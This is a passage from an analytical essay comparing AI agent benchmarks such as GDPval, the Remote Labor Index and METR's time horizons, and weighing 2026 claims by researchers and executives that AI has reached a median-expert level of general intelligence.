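The two tests also use different kinds of professional. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years' experience, and its experts averaged 14. They had records of promotion and passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. They are probably harder to match than the median member of their occupations. The Remote Labor Index's Upwork freelancers averaged $23,364 in earnings and 2,341 hours of work on the platform, a little over a year of full-time work. GDPval values its experts' time at about $54 an hour, while the freelance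 projects work out to about $22 an hour. Agents do worse against the lower-paid and apparently less experienced group, so stronger human competition can't explain their low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

OpenAI says it paid its experts well, but we know little else about their pay. Contributors without much incentive may write tasks that lack the complications of real work, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI.

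### Judging the results

GDPval's published scores come from 220 of its tasks. For each task, OpenAI collected three attempts from every model, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work, giving nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The graders worked in the relevant occupation and saw both pieces of work unlabeled. They could call a tie, and a comparison usually took over an hour.

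The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over 2,000 comparisons, but graders who recognise AI work and dislike it would lower every model's score.

The Remote Labor Index instead has three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. Each evaluator decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators use the freelancer's work as the reference, so the comparison isn't blind. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of evaluators pass the AI's work.

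Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, compared with 71% for GDPval. RLI's higher figure is weak evidence of more reliable grading, because nearly every project failed when the test came out. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail almost every project. High agreement will be more informative now that agents pass more often.

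A third test, Mercor's APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 480 tasks take people about two hours on average. In one, the agent must calculate the value to shareholders of turning a company into a property trust, using a folder that also contains files on other companies. An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February, 30%. Professionals completed only a sample of the tasks, and the contributors had used language models to make the tasks harder. We have no score for professionals on the same checklist, so we can't tell how close 30% is to the median expert's score.

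| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Assignments from 44 occupations | Freelance projects, mostly design and media | Banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 for published scores) | 240 | 480 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only relevant ones | Only relevant ones | Many irrelevant ones |
| Standard | Preference over a professional's work | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Facts on a checklist |
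| Judge | Experts | Trained human evaluators | AI model |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

### The scores so far

In OpenAI's first results, GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons with professionals, and the later models o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 won 29.1%, 35.2% and 39.0%. Counting ties raises GPT-4o's rate only slightly, to 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, partly because its documents and slides looked better.

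GPT-5.2 Pro then raised the record win-or-tie rate to 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so it won more than twice as often as it lost. Counting each tie as half a win gives it 67%, and the ordinary GPT-5.2, with 50% wins and 21% ties, gets about 60%. When 14% of comparisons are ties, wins equal losses at a win-or-tie rate of 57%, not the 50% that the conference version of *GDPval* treats as parity. Both GPT-5.2 models are ahead of the professionals by either standard.

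These are averages over all comparisons, but the threshold requires a model to at least match professionals on most individual tasks. OpenAI's breakdown of the 2025 models shows some occupations where every model did poorly and others where several were near parity. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is large enough that it probably reached parity on most of the tasks, but an average can't establish this.

For newer models, the available comparison is often GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's adaptation of GDPval. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, which means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. As Brand and Burnham described the test in February, an AI model judges the work and none of it is by humans, so the ratings rank the models but don't measure how either compares with a professional.

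Progress on the Remote Labor Index came later and faster.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result is also reported as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had assessed before the American government restricted access to Fable 5. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The testers' later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects.

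In October, Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 at 20.8%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The November figure of 41.3% comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard of 10 November. The report's figures for the next three models match Scale's October list, which makes 41.3% credible, but it would be good to see the project-level results before putting much weight on it. Sampling error alone couldn't produce a jump from 21% to 41% on 240 projects, since the margin of error on each figure is roughly five or six points.

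Some of the rise since 2025 may come from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. By July, agents had a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent criticised the work until the first had fixed it or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 a project, but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

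The models themselves must have improved a lot, because better conditions don't explain all of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 had already received more time and software but scored only 3.75%. In July, with the newer tools, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's rate or less.

### Why GPT-5.2 could pass one test and fail the other

The freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length may not explain why agents do worse on them. On GDPval, models win most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less often as the tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly better. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art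 that would take a person hours.

A stricter pass mark doesn't explain the gap either. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In nearly half of their ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in another 23% they judged it better. In about 29% they judged it unfit for use, including 3% where it would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, then more than 80% of its work was usable. Its automation rate was 1.7% on the freelance projects, where the standard is roughly whether a client would accept the work. Using the same standard for both would therefore widen the gap. The experts weren't paying for the work, which may have made them more forgiving than a client, but probably not by enough to close a gap of 80 points.

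Nor can untidy surroundings be the reason, because both tests supply the relevant files and leave out the irrelevant ones.

The most likely explanation is that the kinds of work differ. GDPval mostly calls for research and writing, delivered as text or ordinary office files. Freelance projects often require an agent to look closely at what it has made, work in graphical software, and keep many files consistent. Scale Labs analyzed the first agents' failures and found poor quality in 45.6%, incomplete work in 35.7%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that changed shape between two views. The agents succeeded mainly in audio, logos and advertisements, report writing, and finding data.

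In one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. The work might have satisfied a client who only needed a picture, but it would have been useless to one who planned to build the bathroom.

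GPT-5 had a milder version of the same weakness on GDPval. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted it to convert each document into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The model could detect faults when it inspected its output, so part of the weakness came from how it approached the task.

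This difficulty affects AI judges too. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on older agents, whose projects human evaluators had passed at a combined rate of 3.3%. It then passed far too many projects from two newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people had passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI judges are therefore reasonable for deciding which model is better, but shouldn't be used to decide whether a model has reached a human standard.

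The mix of work in a test matters as much as the score when judging whether agents meet the median-expert threshold. GDPval favours work that language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index favours work they are weaker at, because its projects had to produce something evaluators could see or hear. A 41% automation rate on these projects doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of remote work, since the rate could be higher or lower for a different sample.

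### What neither test includes

In most jobs, someone first has to work out what the task is. GDPval's prompts describe it in full, including where to find the data and how to lay out the result. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on an earlier set of the tasks, using prompts that left out such details and averaged 42% of the original length. It did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. A professional who knew the client or the company would already have much of that context.

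All three tests also give the agent one request and grade one final result. A freelancer can ask what the client meant or send a draft, and some of the human work in the Remote Labor Index may have benefited from this. Scale Labs has a separate test of whether agents ask questions when they should. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led that test in October with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

Brand and Burnham conclude that progress on these tests should track how useful AI is, but that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do. They also found a problem specific to GDPval. About 5% of its tasks assume a date that has now passed, so a newer model can look up what happened. One such task asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of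 2025.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that researchers tend to test agents on what is easy to test. Tests that can be run quickly and repeatedly need tidy tasks with clear endings, and much of working life isn't like that. The analysis tested agents on three tasks from the writer's own job. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that was still too inaccurate and stilted to publish after about forty comments. The agents did worst at copying an article from Google Docs into a newsletter system, which is dull but easy for a person. One agent transferred the main text but invented the footnotes.

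The results are weak evidence about office work in general, because they come from three tasks and one judge, who knew that a machine had done the work. The models are also several generations old. But GDPval would miss failures of this kind, because they arose in work that nobody had prepared for the agent beforehand.

There is one respect in which these tests may ask too much. A workplace can use an agent that often fails, provided that checking its work is cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues model an employee who lets the AI try once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

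$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the AI's working time, $R$ the time for review, $H$ the time the employee would need alone, and $w$ the AI's win rate. On average $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but with its 39% win rate the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. GPT-4o slowed people down.

Since $M$ is tiny, the arrangement saves time once $w$ exceeds $R/H$, or about 27%. With the same review time, a win rate of 60% would make the work about one and a half times faster. An agent can be worth using well below the median-expert threshold, so a company's decision to use one doesn't show that the agent has reached it. The calculation leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which in medicine or law could outweigh many hours saved.

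### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its suite consists mostly of software tasks that a program can score, from jobs of a few seconds to jobs of many hours. METR has people with the relevant skills do the tasks, or estimates the time where it can't, and runs each agent on them repeatedly. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

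$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours or that it can replace a person for that long.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

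By then the models were becoming too capable for the test. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. When an agent completes nearly every task, too few hard ones are left to show where its success rate falls to half. The estimates also depend on the statistical analysis. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models, including some of those above, by up to 20%. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" is good evidence of a large improvement over GPT-5, but it can't be used to rank two models that are both above the range the suite can measure.

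The type of task makes an even bigger difference. Epoch AI's analysis cites a finding that horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent reads the screen and clicks, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. This fits the poor early results on freelance projects, many of which need graphical software. The time-horizon method doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index itself, because agents there are no less likely to succeed on projects that take humans longer.

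METR has also tried comparing people and agents by cost, which avoids the need for ever longer tasks. Its expenditure horizon is the amount of spending beyond which an agent costs more than a person for the same result. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, describes a trial on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which people have found improvements of about 1% at an estimated $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1% to 1.5%, with expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars. These results cover only one task so far.

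### From half the time to four times out of five

Few employers would be content with work that succeeds half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. A simple model predicts how much shorter it should be. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, whatever the task is. Its success rate then halves with each additional $h$ minutes:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

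If an agent's failure rate is constant, its 80% horizon is $h\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32h$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon. On an earlier version of its task suite, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. A constant failure rate would therefore imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

The two horizons also determine the steepness of METR's curve, with $\beta$ at about 0.58, so we can compare the predictions for other task lengths.

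| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99.5% | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 21% |

METR's curve is much flatter. Opus 4.5 failed more of the short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and the curve also gives it a fair chance at tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon. (The last row extends the curve to lengths at which METR had little data, so the 21% is only rough.)

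If mistakes simply accumulated over time, this agent would have failed few half-hour tasks. It failed one in five, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Some short tasks contain a step that the agent usually gets wrong, and some long ones consist of steps that it nearly always gets right. Mistakes may still occur at a constant rate within any one task, but a single rate for all tasks doesn't fit the results.

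The flat curve also means that a small change in success rate can shift the 50% horizon considerably. If an agent's success rate on tasks near its horizon rises from 50% to 55%, and its odds of success on other tasks improve in the same proportion, its horizon becomes about 1.4 times as long. A doubled horizon can therefore reflect a fairly modest gain in the share of tasks completed.

The horizon doesn't distinguish between two ways an agent can have an 80% success rate. The agent may fail each task one time in five, in which case retrying will often work if someone notices the failure. Or it may always fail the same fifth of the tasks, in which case retrying is useless, but an employer can learn which tasks to keep for people. Real agents presumably do some of each.

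Skilled people also fail some half-hour tasks, so judging Opus 4.5 fairly would require knowing how often they fail the same ones. Still, an 80% success rate is low for tasks of this length. Someone who gave the agent 16 such tasks, which would take a person a little over seven hours, should expect about three to fail and would have to check all 16 to find out which.

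## The claim that the threshold has already been met

An agent that fails one short task in five could still match the median expert, because experts fail too. Several prominent people think that current agents already reach human level, or say things that sound like it. None of them gives the whole argument for the median-expert threshold, but it would go roughly like this:

1. The model is general. It can take on nearly any task that needs no physical work.
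2. On most of the tasks people have tried, its work is at least as good as a median professional's.
3. Where it still falls short, the model has the ability and only the harness is missing.
4. So an agent built on a current model already meets the threshold.

### Where the claim comes from

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the models of the day were general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they did, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they knew, and their ability to learn a new task from a description or a few examples. They considered the last especially important because it extends a model's range from what was in its training data to anything a user can describe. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though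 later computers are far faster and more reliable.

They wanted a scorecard with many dimensions and set no pass mark. They also conceded that models could pass law and medical exams without being fully qualified lawyers or doctors, since developers often trained them for the exact types of question asked. Morris and colleagues cite the essay as an example of the view that language models are already AGIs, but their own scale put that year's chatbots one level below the threshold.

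In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks gave the claim a more academic defence in a *Nature* comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted by Tech Policy Press) and judge what is sufficient by clear cases such as human beings. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two. However, they also consider any exact threshold arbitrary, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence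 Here?*, so they don't offer a test that a model could fail.

The idea that only the harness is missing appears in *AGI is Here*, a post from the same month on the forum LessWrong by a programmer who calls himself Gordon. He had been using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for about two weeks. His criteria for AGI were that an AI can think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thought the models plainly met the first three, and he blamed most of their remaining failures on their harnesses. When commenters pressed him, he said he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI.

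Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, brought the claim to a much larger audience on 3 September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) reports that he connected the AGI era with computer use, a model's ability to operate ordinary programs through the screen. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials don't make the claim.

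Brockman had been more precise in April. According to a transcript published by Versolexis, he expected AGI within the next couple of years and described it as still jagged, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This standard is close to testable, and Astra doesn't clearly meet it. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

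Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had said much the same in March, when he pointed to the popularity of an agent program called OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, although AI limited to certain tasks has traditionally been called narrow rather than general. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so Huang had a commercial reason to praise it.

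| Who | Date | Meaning of AGI | Test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 2023 | Competence across a wide range of tasks, including untrained ones | None, a scorecard instead |
| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | Breadth and depth like an individual human's | Tiers of evidence, no exact threshold |
| Gordon, in *AGI is Here* | February 2026 | Thinking, planning, achieving goals, attempting most human tasks | None |
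| Brockman | September 2026 | A "fuzzy" concept, linked to computer use | None |
| Huang | September 2026 | Not stated | None |

None of them uses the median-expert threshold, so they could all be right by their own definitions without settling whether agents match half of skilled professionals.

### How others reacted

Shane Legg, who helped write the ladder that the threshold comes from, called it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's summary of a *Financial Times* report. His view carries some weight because he has long worked on the definition, but he works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the summary doesn't give his reasons. He also stands by his forecast, which puts minimal AGI in the future.

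Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but an agent could have one such failure and still match experts on most tasks. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a more damaging objection. She asked which humans Astra is supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Without answers, she said, there is no stable measure by which to judge that Astra has reached AGI. Her objection also counts against anyone who is confident that it hasn't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

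In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd thinks the label also does harm. People expect AGI to bring enormous changes, such as explosive economic growth. If they hear that it is already here and see life go on as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and stop preparing for it. Gordon used the word to wake people up, but one commenter on his post feared, like Todd, that it would do the opposite, leaving readers underwhelmed and likely to ignore the next warning. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it isn't evidence about what agents can do.

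### Is the model general?

Hardly anyone disputes that today's models are broad. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people define intelligence in machines, traces the term AGI to a reaction against narrow systems. If AGI only means a system that isn't limited to one task, as a chess computer is, there is a strong case that it already exists. But according to Mitchell's history, researchers used the term to describe an ambition, which doesn't establish what level of performance counts as AGI or how to measure it.

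According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas now draws this distinction himself, treating level of intelligence and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He would therefore date AGI to the arrival of language models, much as Sloan does. But if a barely articulate model can be general, generality is no evidence that an agent does an accountant's job as well as the median accountant.

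The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues has a similar problem. They say that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current models have it too. But a bright 16-year-old has general intelligence and can't prepare a company's tax return, so showing that a model is as generally intelligent as a person doesn't show that it is as good as a professional. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters here because readers may take AGI to include expert performance.

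Some philosophers who discussed the comment on Daily Nous raised objections that don't affect the threshold. Tim Maudlin argued that a gigantic table of stored answers could imitate a person without being intelligent, so good output alone can't prove intelligence. That may be true, but the threshold depends only on how good the output is. Will Conner complained that the comment too quickly dismissed the idea that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. The ladder has a separate rating for autonomy, so an agent that waits for instructions can still qualify.

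Daniel Story's objection is more relevant. He noticed that the comment starts with a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks, then describes counting tasks that require a body as biased. The threshold excludes physical work, so his example doesn't apply. But it would be a mistake to do the same with office work by setting a standard of "most tasks" and then excluding the ones that are hard for models.

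Defenders answer such lists of failures by pointing out that no human can do everything either. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection and to Walsh's eight-year-old example, but it doesn't help much with the median-expert threshold, which compares the agent with a different group of skilled people for each task. A lawyer's inability to translate doesn't excuse an agent that translates badly, because nobody would hire the lawyer to translate. Still, critics are wrong to treat failing the threshold as proof that an agent is narrow.

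### Does its work match a median professional's?

The most systematic attempt to check the September statements is *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, including the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions.

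The comparison also includes a test by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus pointed to these criteria in his response to Huang. Unlike the September statements, the test has a pass mark set in advance.

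| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% |

These percentages don't measure how many professionals Astra would match. Its 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam would put it ahead of the median office worker if that worker would score 50%, but far behind if that worker would score 90%. The only direct comparison with people among the AGI Society's headline results comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Nobody solves these puzzles for a living, so the result doesn't show how Astra compares with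 skilled experts, and the test's makers caution against reading it as proof of AGI.

People often mistakenly compare a model with people in general when the claim is about skilled people. As Todd observes, we don't hire randomly selected people for most jobs. Chen and colleagues' lowest tier rests on a comparison with people in general. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans, but being mistaken for a person in conversation requires no professional skill.

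Choosing favourable tasks is just as easy. Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions have answers that a computer can check, so they resemble the material that developers train on. Gordon judged the models mainly by the code they wrote for him, which he rated above what he would expect from a junior engineer. A commenter replied that Gordon was working in the area the models were most designed for and that they are much less competent elsewhere.

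Todd instead chose tasks that the models do badly. Writing when Claude Opus 4.6 was current, he thought nearly anyone could outdo them at running a project that lasts several days, simple web navigation, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning over periods longer than their context allows. He added that they couldn't match children at Pokémon. Some of this is out of date, since Astra's 72.6% on computer operation doesn't look like the work of a system that almost anyone could beat. More importantly, a list of failures can't by itself refute a claim about most tasks, just as a list of olympiad medals can't prove it. Todd also discusses Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which requires an AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Todd's examples show that the models don't meet that definition, but they count against the median-expert threshold only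 if they represent a large share of professional work or if the threshold requires particular abilities.

### Average and share of tasks give different answers

The best evidence for the claim is GDPval, where GPT-5.2 Pro had an average win rate of 67%, counting each tie as half a win. By that average, the model comfortably passes the threshold.

The threshold asks for the share of tasks on which the agent is at or above the median, and an average of 67% leaves this surprisingly open. Let $s$ be that share and $\bar p$ the average win rate. For a given $s$, the average is highest when the agent wins every comparison on the tasks where it reaches the median and just under half of them everywhere else. Therefore

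$$\bar p < s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s > 2\bar p - 1$$

With $\bar p = 0.67$, GPT-5.2 Pro could reach the median on anywhere from 34% to 100% of the tasks. Only an average of at least 75% would guarantee that it does so on more than half, so the published average doesn't prove that it passes. Its true share is probably well above 34%, because few agents win every comparison on one group of tasks and narrowly lose on the rest.

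On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 did as well as the freelancer on 41% of projects. This is below half as an average, even though ties count fully in the agent's favour. If the same projects would pass on a second attempt, it is also below half as a share. (If luck plays a large part, the share on which the agent would succeed at least half the time could be anywhere up to 82%.)

Which of the two tests is more like professional work as a whole? Suppose Fable 5.2 would do as well on GDPval as GPT-5.2 Pro did, which is a guess, though a cautious one for a much newer model. Let $w$ be the fraction of professional work that resembles GDPval, and assume the rest resembles the freelance projects. By average, the agent passes if

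$$0.67w + 0.41(1-w) \ge 0.5$$

which holds once $w$ is a little over a third. Repeating the calculation for the share of tasks gives a different answer depending on how the GDPval wins are distributed.

| Method of counting | Work like GDPval needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Average win rate | About a third |
| Share of tasks, if the agent reaches the median on all GDPval tasks | About 15% |
| Share of tasks, if it reaches the median on 34% of GDPval tasks | No amount is enough |

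The figures are rough because the two tests use different judges and treat ties differently, but they show where the disagreement lies. Two people could accept that the model is general and accept every published score, yet disagree about whether it meets the threshold, because one thinks most professional work consists of well-specified documents and the other doesn't. The argument depends on the second premise, and in particular on the unstated assumption that the tasks people have tried are typical of the rest. Both tests leave out conversations with clients and work whose results take months to appear, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption. A large, representative sample of work, with wins, ties and losses reported for each task, could settle the matter.

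### Is only the harness missing?

The harness premise matters only to people who accept that present agents don't match professionals on most tasks but think they should count as having met the threshold anyway. Gordon, for example, was confident that current models could make a peanut butter sandwich given a few weeks and some advances in robotics, perhaps using millions of tokens.

Todd replies that some of the gaps look to him like gaps in the model's own skills. Even if they aren't, he argues, building the right harness is a big part of the problem, so if nobody has built it, we don't yet have AGI. This second reply seems clearly right for a claim about what agents already do. Otherwise any model that might succeed with some future harness would already count as AGI, and no failure could count against the claim. Another commenter on Gordon's post preferred to call AGI "latent", which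 fits the harness premise much better than "here".

Results since February also let us test the premise itself. Opus 4.6, one of the two models Gordon had in mind, scored 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index. If the harness had been the only obstacle, Opus 4.8, a slightly newer model in the same series, should have done very well with the better tools that agents had by July, but it scored only 8.3%. The Fable models brought much larger gains, which suggests that better models mattered more than better harnesses.

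Computer use is a second test. In an interview reported in Chinese by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman described the past two years as a "connector era". Developers had to write a separate connection for each program, and a model couldn't use software that had none. Astra can operate many of these programs through the screen, so an obstacle that did lie outside the model has largely gone. Its scores on office tasks and business workflows are still far from perfect, and missing connections can no longer explain most of the failures.

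Brockman also said that some of the instructions OpenAI had written during the year to show models how to do things inside the company had become a net burden. Astra found better methods without them. This helps defenders of the claim a little, because it suggests that a capable model needs less hand-built support than people assume. But it also means that a better model replaced the support, which counts against the view that the models were already good enough and needed only the right harness.

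Even if every task has some harness with which the model does well, it doesn't follow that any single agent does well on most tasks. If ten harnesses each worked for a different tenth of all tasks, together they would cover every task, but an agent using only one of them would pass just 10%. A developer could combine the harnesses and add software that picks the right one for each task. The result would be a legitimate agent, but someone would have to build it and test it on tasks it wasn't designed for.

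Combining results from separate models is the same mistake. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for a famous mathematics problem. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The result may be strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't count towards Astra's own score.

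A fair test would fix the model and the harness before anyone chose the tasks. It would also count any later adaptation as human work. If an insurance company needs a programmer to spend three weeks fitting an agent to its claims system, the programmer has supplied some of the skill the agent then appears to have.

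## Whether expertise requires novel reasoning, and how it is tested

A new employee at that insurance company would also have to learn the claims system, but probably wouldn't need a programmer's help for three weeks. Some critics of language models think this difference matters more than any score on familiar work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experts can solve problems whose method of solution nobody taught them.
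2. A language model does well only where its training data contain the method, or something close to it.
3. Unfamiliar problems turn up regularly in professional work.
4. So a model can match experts on known tasks and still fail to match them at their jobs.

Researchers can test the claim about language models with experiments, and the results changed a great deal during 2026. It is harder to measure how often unfamiliar problems come up at work.

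### Skill and the efficiency of gaining it

François Chollet made the best-known version of the claim about models in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). He distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. Two chess players with the same rating are equally skilled, but if one needed 500 games to reach it and the other needed 50 million, the first learns far more efficiently.

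Chollet's formal definition is elaborate. In simplified form, it takes the tasks on which a system reaches a given level of skill and averages a ratio over them:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

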